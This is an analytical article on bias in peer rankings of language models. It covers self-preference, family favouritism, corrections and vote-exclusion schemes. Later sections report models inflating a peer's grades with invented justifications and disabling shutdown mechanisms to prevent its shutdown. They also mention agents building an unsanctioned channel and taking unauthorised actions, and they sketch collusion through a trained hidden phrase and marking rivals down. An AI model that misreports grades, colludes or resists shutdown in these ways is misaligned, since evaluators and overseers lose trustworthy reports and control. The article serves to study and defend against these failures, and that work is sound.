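The closest test to a real peer ranking comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper. Eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then saw all eight answers to a question, without names and in random order, marked them on five criteria and ranked them from first to eighth.

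For each answer, the researchers subtracted the place that its own model gave it from the average place that the other seven gave it:

rank bias = average place from the other graders − place from the answer's own model.

A positive number means that the model placed its own answer closer to the top. The average was 1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. Because all eight graders rank the same answer, a model doesn't get a high figure merely by writing well. All eight models favoured themselves, but by very different amounts:

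| Grader | Rank bias | Own mark minus others' mark (0–5 scale) | Rivals it placed below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
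| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

A severe grader's low marks can hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other graders did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other graders gave it an average rank of about 2.0, so much of that preference was justified. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked itself near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other graders ranked it.

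The last column can be used to check for self-preference without an outside standard. Each pair of answers has one winner, so in any correct ranking the eight models would beat half of their rivals on average. They placed themselves above 65.2%. With seven rivals each, the extra 15.2 percentage points come to 1.07 places, so the models overrated themselves by about one place on average, whatever the correct order is. The published figure of 1.22 is higher because each grader that moves itself up also pushes its rivals down. This lowers the places that models receive from the other graders, which are used for comparison.

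Weak graders that rank almost at random could explain some of this excess, because they would put themselves near the middle. But the two largest biases belong to GPT models whose answers ranked second and fourth, so random ranking is unlikely to explain most of it.

When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, the bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. It varied much less by specialty than by grader, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

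In 200 simulated consultations between a model and a patient, however, the average bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the graders saw. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias fell from 2.94 places to an average of 0.89. Measuring a grader's bias on one task and subtracting it on another could therefore make the ranking worse.

The physicians' review of the answers is not yet finished, so nobody can say how much of any one model's preference is justified. The study also has only one answer per model for each question.

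### Recognition and familiar style

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In their tests on news summaries, models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that this evidence came from three models. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the summary tests with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. With their control in place, both models preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own, by about 18 to 23 points.

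Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, also in 2024. They found that graders give higher marks to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it tends to be low for the model's own writing. Self-preference would then follow from familiarity, even if the grader didn't recognise the text as its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether familiarity or recognition explains self-preference in nine open models. It reports a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of answers least surprising to each grader, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation there. On medical tasks it was 1.03, which means there was very little self-preference. Recognition made a clearer difference,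 with a ratio of 1.88 when a grader correctly identified a programming answer as its own.

This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model with a distinctive style will be easier to identify, and its answers may also fit its own taste better. Models also don't reliably recognise their own text. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

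*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tried to remove style by having models judge selections that they and other models had made, which contained no characteristic wording. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders. They take this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But familiarity probably depends mostly on wording, which the experiment removed, so the result fits a stylistic explanation at least as well.

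In the medical study, graders also favoured their own answers, even though they saw no names and were told not to guess. When the researchers added the names for a subset of questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The best-supported explanation at present is that models reward the kind of writing they produce, without necessarily recognising it as their own.

Self-preference may not occur in every setting. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that models shared a preference for model-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. It also reports a study of four mid-sized model families in which an automatic checker decided which answers were valid. That study found no self-preference, though it could not rule out effects smaller than 13 points.

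### What corrections achieve

The easiest correction is to ask a grader to reason before it votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this lowered the harmful share, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest shares. Roytburg and colleagues found much less consistent benefits with their control in place, and Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning may help a grader solve the problem correctly without making it fairer to other models.

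If style causes self-preference, giving all the answers the same style should reduce it. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each comparison to sound more attractive. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for that of Llama-3.1-70B. But the rewriting model also influences every answer in the ranking, and it may remove real differences in clarity, which graders should reward.

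Yang and colleagues instead had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of the five won overall. The idea is that a familiar style will not decide all five choices as easily as it decides one. On four models with a strong bias towards themselves, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Asking graders for reasons first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

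Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, corrected the ratings after the votes were in. UDA stands for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered the same questions and judged every pair of answers. The method works in four steps:

1. A language program turns the two competing answers, and the grader's own answer to the same question, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
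2. A small neural network compares the lists. If a competing answer closely resembles the grader's own, the vote may reflect self-preference.
3. The network adjusts the result of the contest and the size of the Elo update.
4. During training, the network learns adjustments that bring each grader's ratings closer to the average of all the graders' ratings.

The correction uses no human labels. Before it, the models' Elo scores for themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average score from the other graders. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. An Elo scale has no natural zero, so these percentages are useful only for comparing before and after. On 100 new questions with human labels, the average correlation between one grader's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

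The plain average of all ten graders' uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89. Anyone running a peer ranking already has that average, so UDA would mostly help an evaluator who trains it once and later wants to use a single grader.

UDA also shows that graders can agree more without becoming more accurate. When the researchers removed the information about the grader's own answer, the graders' ratings moved even closer together, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most graders share a bias, the method may reinforce it.

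### Counting a model's own vote

Unlike a single-judge evaluation, a peer ranking can leave out the grader's opinion of itself. The two best-known schemes differ on whether to do so. Li and colleagues found that Peer Rank did worse when self-votes had zero weight, while Agents-as-Peers excludes self-ratings.

When graders compare answers in pairs, a vote for oneself is also a vote against the opponent. Deleting the grader's score for itself removes only half of it. Suppose that three models are equally good and that graders B and C judge fairly, while grader A awards itself every contest. The table shows the win rates:

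| | Contestant A | Contestant B | Contestant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grader B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grader C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of all scores | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Average without self-scores | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average without graders' own contests | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In grader A's row, B and C each score 0.25 because they lost every contest against A and split their contests with each other evenly. If we delete only A's score for itself, A still comes first, because those losses still count in B's and C's averages. The three models tie, as they should, only when we exclude each grader's judgments of all contests it takes part in.

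The remaining advantage shrinks quickly as the cohort grows. With 12 models, counting every vote would put A 4.5 percentage points ahead of its equals. Deleting only the self-scores would leave it 0.4 points ahead, and dropping its contests would leave it no advantage.

The difference also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' result. They describe setting the weight of each model's score for itself to zero, which leaves its votes against its opponents in place. In the three-model matrix from the introduction, this lowers the win rates from 0.617, 0.533 and 0.350 to 0.525, 0.450 and 0.225. Their sum falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the figures are too low as a group, whether or not the order is right.

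In the main test of Peer Rank, the other graders underrated GPT-4. Their average included contests in which a grader, such as Claude, compared its own answer with GPT-4's, so self-preference may explain some of the underrating. A fair test of self-exclusion would have dropped those contests too.

How to exclude a self-vote depends on the form of the judgment. In a full ranking, deleting the grader's own place and renumbering the others has the same effect as dropping the pairwise contests that include its answer. If the grader marks each answer separately, deleting its mark for itself is enough, provided that its own answer did not affect its marks for the others. It may have done so in Agents-as-Peers, because each grader saw its own answer beside the rest and was told to spread its marks. Leaving a grader's own answer out of its prompt would prevent this, but each grader would then see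 a slightly different set of answers.

Excluding self-votes can change a real ranking. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average place of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's place for itself, the published figures give Sol about 4.67 and Sonnet about 4.47, so they change places. The rest of the order stays the same. (This calculation doesn't renumber the remaining places.)

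Excluding models from grading pairs that include their own answers has two drawbacks. Each pair loses two graders, which hardly matters with 66 models but leaves only one grader per pair when there are three. Also, if only one model has the right answer, it loses the one vote that would have supported it. Chen, Wei and colleagues showed that strong models are usually right when they vote for themselves.

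Evaluators should leave self-votes out by default. A justified self-vote and a biased one look the same in the score matrix, and the bias varies too much between graders and tasks for evaluators to safely subtract a standard amount. If the other graders underrate the best model, a sample of human verdicts can reveal this more reliably than the model's self-vote.

Self-votes are still worth collecting, and the ranking is worth publishing both with and without them. If two models change places between the two versions, as Sol and Sonnet do, readers should treat them as tied until there is outside evidence of which is better.

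## Favouritism between particular models

Excluding self-votes stops a model from raising its own score directly, but the model still grades its developer's other entries and its closest rivals. In family favouritism, a grader tends to overrate answers from models that share its developer or lineage. In reciprocal favouritism, two graders each rate the other higher than the rest of the cohort does. Both can arise without intent, and the next section covers deliberate coordination.

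### Splitting a mark into four parts

To look for both kinds of favouritism, an evaluator can add a fourth part, a remainder, to the earlier formula for separating quality from severity:

mark = cohort mean + contestant's quality − grader's severity + remainder.

The remainder is specific to this pairing of grader and contestant. Psychologists use the same split, called the social relations model, to analyse how people in a group rate one another.

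In this constructed example, five models mark one another out of 10:

| | Contestant A | Contestant B | Contestant C | Contestant D | Contestant E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | – | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Grader B | 8.1 | – | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Grader C | 8.5 | 8.0 | – | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Grader D | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | – | 6.0 |
| Grader E | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | – |

A and B each give the other 0.6 points too much, but this is hard to see in the table. B grades every model strictly, so its mark for A is still slightly lower than the other graders' average.

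Let r be the average mark a model receives and g the average mark it gives, both measured from the cohort mean. With n models and no self-marks, the least-squares estimates are

quality = (r + g/(n − 1)) / (1 − 1/(n − 1)²)

severity = −(g + r/(n − 1)) / (1 − 1/(n − 1)²).

The formulas combine r and g because self-exclusion makes strong models look slightly stricter than they are.

The cohort mean is 7.06. A receives 8.15 on average and gives 6.90, so r is 1.09, g is −0.16 and A's quality is 1.12. The same calculation gives B a severity of 0.38. B's expected mark for A is therefore 7.06 + 1.12 − 0.38 = 7.80. The actual mark is 8.1, which leaves a remainder of +0.30, and A's mark for B has the same remainder. Marks among C, D and E have remainders of +0.10, and marks between those three and the favoured pair, A and B, have remainders of −0.10.

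The method identifies the right pair but recovers only half of the bias, because the extra marks also make A and B look better as contestants and more lenient as graders. With ten models, it would recover 78% of a mutual bias. With four, it could not identify the pair, because favouritism between A and B would produce the same remainders as favouritism between C and D.

To measure reciprocity across a whole cohort, write e(i, j) for the remainder in grader i's mark for contestant j and compute

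reciprocity = Σ 2 × e(i, j) × e(j, i) / Σ (e(i, j)² + e(j, i)²),

where both sums run over all pairs of models. The result is 1 if the remainders always match in both directions, as they do here, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If only A had overrated B, the remainder would have been +0.33 in that direction and −0.03 in the other.

Small cohorts have few pairs for such tests. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a reciprocity of up to about 0.3 could easily be chance. Testing every pair separately at the usual 5% level would flag about two by chance. Same-family pairs are even rarer, and the 12 models in Agents-as-Peers include only three such pairs. More questions make each remainder more precise but do not add pairs. An evaluator can at least split the questions in half and check whether the same remainders appear in both halves.

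### League of LLMs

League of LLMs, which Guo and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, looked for family favouritism among eight models, all released by April 2025. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o1), two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3), and one each from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

The models took turns writing a hard question and a reference answer in mathematics or programming. The other seven answered it, and then every model saw the reference answer and graded all the answers except its own. Graders ranked the mathematics answers and marked the programming answers out of 100. Five runs produced 1,960 judgments in each subject, and each run cost about $1.87 in mathematics and $3.29 in programming.

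At least three people checked every question and reference answer and found none unsolvable or inconsistent. In programming, o3-mini answered well but wrote some of the easiest questions. The researchers judged that 22 of 280 mathematics answers applied a memorised solution to a question that only resembled a familiar one. If related models had memorised the same solution, one might accept the other's mistake, although the reference answer should make this less likely.

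The paper's main figure for ranking stability, 70.7%, is the average overlap between top-four lists in mathematics. On average, two lists share 2.8 of their four models, while random sets of four from eight would share two. The lists probably come from individual graders rather than from the final rankings of the five runs, because the equivalent figure for first place is 43.3%, and five runs make ten pairs, which could only give a multiple of 10%. Models' overall mathematics scores also had standard deviations of 3.3 to 10.8 points out of 100 between runs, so neighbouring models could easily swap places in a single run.

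In programming, OpenAI's models gave one another an average score of 79.9 and gave the other models 70.9, a statistically significant gap of 9 points (p = 0.027). The gap for DeepSeek's models was only 0.8 points and was not significant. Guo and colleagues suggest that shared architecture, training data or style may explain the OpenAI gap, but acknowledge that OpenAI's models may simply have been stronger.

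The published averages make it possible to check how much of the gap comes from quality, because they also determine what graders outside each family thought of the same answers:

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Family's marks for its own models | 79.9 | 68.8 |
| Family's marks for other models | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| Gap | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Outsiders' marks for the family | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| Outsiders' marks for other models | 69.5 | 75.0 |
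| Gap | 7.0 | −1.8 |
| Family's gap minus outsiders' gap | 2.0 | 2.6 |

OpenAI's models put their own family 9 points ahead, but graders outside OpenAI also put it 7 points ahead, so most of the gap reflects a shared opinion. The remaining 2 points are slightly less than DeepSeek's 2.6, so the data do not show that OpenAI's models favour their family more than DeepSeek's do. The paper's significance tests cover only the unadjusted gaps, and either adjusted figure could be due to chance.

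Even if the 2 points are pure favouritism, they have little effect on the ranking. Each OpenAI model gets two of its seven sets of marks from other OpenAI models, so it gains about 0.6 points. That is too little to change any model's place in the programming ranking.

The adjusted gap also doesn't explain why a family rates itself higher. Related graders might recognise a sound but unusual solution that other graders undervalue, or they might overlook the same bug. They may also have recognised each other by name, since the paper doesn't state whether graders saw the models' names. Running the programs on hidden tests would at least show whether the family's extra marks went to code that worked.

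### Family favouritism on checkable tasks

When software can verify the answers, favouritism is easier to distinguish from a justified preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had 12 models check one another's work against lists of yes-or-no criteria. Its family measure is

how often a grader passes a failed criterion in a relative's answer / how often it does so in an unrelated model's answer.

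A value of 1 means no family favouritism, and the grader's own answers don't count. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, has objective criteria because the software runs the code. HealthBench consists of medical conversations and has more subjective criteria. The table shows some of the results:

| Grader | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.95 | 1.10 |
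| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.04 | 1.10 |

GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B were the only OpenAI models in the study, so the two largest figures mean that each passed the other's faulty code unusually often. But GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly, so its ratio of nearly 12 is between two small error rates.

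Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to notice. The researchers tested this for the graders' verdicts on their own code by grouping answers by how often all the graders misjudged them. GPT-oss-120B's ratio for itself fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 among the hardest answers, while GPT-5's fell only from 20.15 to 13.74. The researchers do not report this breakdown for models from the same family, so difficulty may explain part of those figures too.

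On HealthBench, the Claude and Llama graders were harder on their relatives than on other models, but Gemma 3 27B seemed to overrate its small relative Gemma 3 4B. After an adjustment for its general leniency, it scored that model 4.4 points out of 100 higher than a majority of five graders did. The researchers take this as a family effect, but two small models from another family, Qwen, overrated Gemma 3 4B by 4.1 and 4.9 points. Its answers may have qualities that weaker graders overrate. The four-part split would treat a bonus that most graders give as part of the contestant's quality, and would count only a grader's excess over that bonus as favouritism.

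*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives the clearest account of why judges may favour models from their own family. In every family it tested, the same candidate received significantly more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. Judges also assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token on average, meaning that it was more predictable to them. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family advantage by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the statistical model's scale. Most of the effect may therefore come from familiar writing, although a significant part remains unexplained.

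Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave smaller models from its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that its GPT and Gemini judges did not consistently favour models from their own families. Family favouritism, like self-preference, varies too much for a standard correction.

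### What a label can change

Favouritism might also depend on who the grader thinks wrote an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, from August 2026, tested this by changing only the claimed author. The researchers reused sets of 20 story elements that models had selected in their blind experiment. For each of the ten judges, they took 40 pairs of sets that the judge had rated almost equally, with one set by the judge and one by another model. They labelled every set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

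The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale compared with the "other" label. The true author had no significant effect on the rating. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own and lower ratings to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised only the ratings of their "own" sets, and GPT-5.5 lowered only those of the "others". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings under both labels, but by less for its "own".

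The effect also appeared in research proposals that the researchers had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility rating by about 0.1.

In a peer ranking with self-exclusion, a grader's marks count only when they are for another model's answers. If graders were told only that an answer came from another model, that label would lower all the marks but leave the order unchanged, unless some graders reacted more strongly than others. Real names also let a grader distinguish models in its own family from competing ones, and its training data may have included opinions about both. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues with three commercial judges, in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

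If every grader gives Claude a bonus because it thinks highly of Claude, the four-part split will count that bonus as quality. Favouritism will appear in the remainders only if some graders favour Claude more than others do. An evaluator could look for both shared and uneven favouritism by showing graders the same code under different authors' names, including a few invented ones for comparison. Asking graders for a decision, such as whether to accept the code or spend time testing it, would be more informative than asking for their opinion of the author, because a model may express an opinion that doesn't affect its grading.

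Agents-as-Peers already has data for a similar test. Its graders marked the same answers in random order with and without names, so subtracting the scores given without names from those given with names would show how each name affected each grader's scores. The published figures average this effect over all graders, which hides any favouritism between particular models.

### Mutual high marks without an exchange

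No published study appears to have tested directly whether models give each other higher marks in return for high marks. The score matrix alone can't settle the question, because two models trained on similar data will probably favour each other's writing style and give each other high marks anyway.

Exchanging favours also requires information that a typical peer ranking does not provide. To return a favour from model A, model B needs information showing that A gave it a high mark and that the answer it is grading is A's. In a single blind round, graders usually see neither names nor earlier marks, so a high reciprocity score almost certainly comes from similarity between the models.

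An evaluator could test for reciprocity directly by randomly varying what a grader is told about the marks it has received. The evaluator would tell model B that model A had given B's answer a high mark, a low mark or no mark yet, and then ask B to grade the same answer by A each time. B would also grade an answer by a third model, C, under all three messages. If the message changed B's marks for A and C equally, it would have made B more lenient or more severe in general. A change in B's marks for A alone would be evidence of reciprocity.

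A judge's ratings could plausibly depend on how its peers had treated it, since models react to information about their peers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that the same answer could get a different rating when the judge saw context from other models, and that different judges reacted in opposite directions. The experiment varied whether the peers were right or wrong, but not how they had treated the judge.

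### Several entries from one developer

Family favouritism matters more when a developer enters several models. In a cohort of n models, a contestant from a family of f gets f − 1 of its n − 1 peer marks from relatives. If each relative adds a bonus of d points, the contestant's average rises by

d × (f − 1)/(n − 1).

If ten models grade one another and each adds a bonus of 1 point when grading another model from its own developer, a developer's only entry gains nothing. With three entries, each gains 0.22 points in its average grade, and with five, each gains 0.44.

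A developer with several models in the ranking also has more influence over other developers' scores. In League of LLMs, OpenAI's three models supplied three of the seven sets of marks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If all three gave higher marks to a coding style that Claude didn't use, Claude's score would have been lower even if none of them favoured OpenAI's models.

The usual remedy is to cap votes by family. The evaluator first averages the marks that each family gives a contestant and then averages those results across families. Applied to League of LLMs, this would reduce OpenAI's share of the vote on Claude from 43% to 25%. But it can also give relatives more weight than they had before, as the table shows:

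| Contestant | Relatives' share, equal votes | Relatives' share, one vote per family |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 28.6% | 20% |
| DeepSeek model | 14.3% | 20% |
| Claude, Gemini or Qwen model | 0% | 0% |

Each DeepSeek model has one relative among its seven graders, and the cap would raise that relative's share of the vote from one in seven to one in five. A better rule is to exclude marks from a contestant's own family and give every other family one vote. Each contestant in the league would then have four equal votes from other families. The evaluator should first correct for how harshly each family grades, since a harsh family would otherwise lower every score except its own members'.

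Limiting each model family to one vote loses little information if models in the same family grade alike. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), two Gemini judges agreed with each other on 88% of comparisons but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 77% and 79%. The second Gemini judge therefore adds less to a panel than a judge from another family would. However, the limit gives one developer's single weak model as much influence as another developer's three strong ones, so an evaluator may still want to drop graders that perform near chance.

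Models from different families don't give fully independent verdicts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the largest models from five families agreed with one another more than chance would predict, even on criteria that every answer had failed. Because the correct verdict was always "fail", that agreement must have come partly from shared mistakes.

The cap also depends on which models count as a family. Grouping models by developer is easy, but one company's model may have been trained on the output of another company's model and share that model's tendencies. The evaluator could instead group graders whose remainders rise and fall together, though a small cohort may not have enough marks to do this reliably. It is simpler to publish the ranking with and without the family cap, and to list the families, so readers can see which places depend on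 the grouping.

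## Strategic grading, collusion and rules against them

Favouritism can arise without any aim behind it. In strategic grading, a model chooses its marks to improve its own place, or another model's, instead of reporting how good the answers are. This can happen in three ways:

- One grader marks down its rivals.
- Several graders mark down the same rival without communicating, because they have the same reason to do so or the same training.
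- Several graders follow a shared plan, which they have agreed among themselves or which a developer has built into its models.

All three can produce the same score matrix, and so can an honest grader with unusual taste. But they call for different defences. Cutting off communication between graders prevents them from making an agreement, but it doesn't affect a plan they already learned in training.

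### Marking down a rival

Leaving out self-votes does not stop strategic grading. Here is the three-model matrix from the introduction without its diagonal. The numbers now stand for marks between 0 and 1, so a grader can lower one without raising another:

| | Contestant A | Contestant B | Contestant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | – | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Grader B | 0.55 | – | 0.25 |
| Grader C | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |
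| Average | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.225 |

A model can win by giving its rival a low mark. For example, model A leads model B by an average mark of 0.525 to 0.450. If B lowers its mark for A from 0.55 to 0.20, A's average falls to 0.350 and B wins. Any mark below 0.40 would also put B ahead. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Agents-as-Peers.

A single grader has less power in a larger cohort, because it supplies only one of the n − 1 marks in each average. In Agents-as-Peers, Kimi K2.5 finished about 0.16 points behind GPT-5.2. To catch up, Kimi would have had to lower its marks for GPT-5.2 by 0.16 × 11, or nearly 1.8 points on average. DeepSeek's model finished only about 0.02 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and could have caught it by taking off less than a quarter of a point. (The graders had no instruction to compete, so these sums are purely hypothetical.)

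The larger cut would be easy to detect. Splitting each mark into quality, severity and a remainder, as in the previous section, would leave a remainder of about −1.5 for Kimi's marks for GPT-5.2. The smaller cut would leave about −0.2, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in taste. Marking down a rival is therefore hardest to detect when the two models have similar scores, which is also when it helps the grader most.

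Graders can bring down a leader together without communicating. Suppose that each of the three models gives 0.20 to its strongest rival and grades the other honestly. A gives 0.20 to B, while B and C both give 0.20 to A. B's average is then 0.300, C's 0.225 and A's 0.200, so A, the best model, finishes last. Each model can do this without knowing what the others will do, as long as it knows which rival is strongest, which it could learn from an earlier round's scoreboard.

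### A coalition under competence weighting

Competence weighting can make a coalition more powerful. Suppose B and C both report 0.20 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.55 for C, while A still reports 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. This calculation includes self-marks again because Peer Rank counts them.

| Marks and weighting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, equal weights | 0.617 | 0.533 | 0.350 |
| Honest, Peer Rank | 0.690 | 0.588 | 0.222 |
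| Coalition, equal weights | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.433 |
| Coalition, Walsh's PeerRank | 0.333 | 0.694 | 0.472 |
| Coalition, Peer Rank | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.550 |

With equal weights, the coalition wins but A keeps a third of the vote. Peer Rank gives no weight to the model with the lowest score, which is now A. After one round only B's and C's marks count, so A's score is the 0.20 they gave it. Walsh's PeerRank makes each model's weight proportional to its score, so A keeps 22% of the vote.

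Without the self-marks, A still has the lowest average, at 0.200 compared with 0.625 for B and 0.375 for C. Adding Walsh's reward for accurate grading would put A at a further disadvantage. Once Peer Rank has settled, B's and C's marks match the final scores, so B and C would earn full credit. A's marks, which have not changed, would be counted as wrong by 0.40 on average.

If B and C come from the same developer, an evaluator can ignore their marks for each other and give the pair a single vote. B then scores 0.50 and C scores 0.20, both from A's marks, while A scores 0.20 from the pair's vote. B and C can no longer raise each other's scores, but they can still lower A's, and B still ranks first.

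In an ordinary peer ranking, each grader works in a separate call and cannot message the others, so they cannot easily agree to collude. However, a developer can coordinate its models without messages, for example by training them to use a harmless phrase in their answers and to give higher marks to any answer that contains it. The phrase would still be visible if the graders were blinded to the models' names.

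### Graders that protect a peer

Potter and colleagues (2026) reported that models also graded strategically to save a peer, by raising its mark. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, they tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that put another model at risk of shutdown.

In one task, the model under test marks 20 of its peer's outputs against a benchmark, knowing that the peer will be shut down if the score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose outputs that should fail. In another task, the model summarises a year of financial results and gives a grade from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the guidelines call for a C, which triggers the shutdown. The model also reads a company file or a stored memory describing how well it has worked with the peer, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

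Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for accepting wrong answers to lift its peer over the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, arguing that the peer deserved an appeal first. An open refusal does less harm to a ranking than an inflated grade, because an evaluator can see that a grade is missing, whereas an inflated one looks like any other.

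The behaviour was unprompted in the sense that nobody told the models to protect the peer, but the researchers had supplied both a relationship with the peer and a threat to it. All eight models protected peers, by misreporting or by other means such as disabling the shutdown mechanism. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more strongly.

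The main result has held up reasonably well. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different figures when they reran Gemini 3 Flash on their unchanged set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the service. A rate measured in one month may therefore be a poor estimate of the next month's rate.

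The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark, which made no significant difference in the four models tested. The behaviour therefore does not look like loyalty among AI systems, and may be a general reluctance to harm a colleague. If so, the stakes and the relationship matter more than whether the colleague is a human or an AI. If an evaluator announced that the lowest-ranked contestant would be shut down, some graders might raise the marks of every weak contestant, making those contestants harder to tell apart in the ranking.

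These experiments do not show whether a model would mark down a rival, because the grader was not competing with the model it graded. One could test this by telling a random half of the graders that their own survival depends on their rank, then comparing the marks the two halves give their closest rivals. Another group should be told only that the rival's survival is at stake, to separate the effect of competition from that of pity. Until there are reliable results, the sensible precaution is to keep any mention of consequences out of the grading prompt.

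Evaluators also should not assume that their graders are isolated from one another. The replication cites the recent attack by OpenAI's internal agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents built an unsanctioned message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. They were not grading anything, but the case shows that models can create a communication channel that nobody intended them to have.

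### When marks feed training

Once marks are used in training, a model can grade strategically without planning to. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model's outputs a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. What the model learns depends on which outputs the reward applies to.

If the developer uses peers' marks only to reward answers, the models learn to write what the graders like. That can distort the answers, but it doesn't directly train a model to grade differently. Training does so when it also covers the model's grading replies and the reward is the model's own rank. In the first example above, B wins whenever its mark for A falls below 0.40. If B's marks vary a little from run to run, training reinforces the low ones, and B learns to mark A down. In a cohort of 12, each mark makes up only an eleventh of an average, so the signal is weak,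 but it can add up over a long training run.

Selection can have the same effect without any reward. A developer that trains several versions of a model and releases the highest-ranked one will tend to pick a version that grades its rivals harshly, even if nobody looks at how the versions grade.

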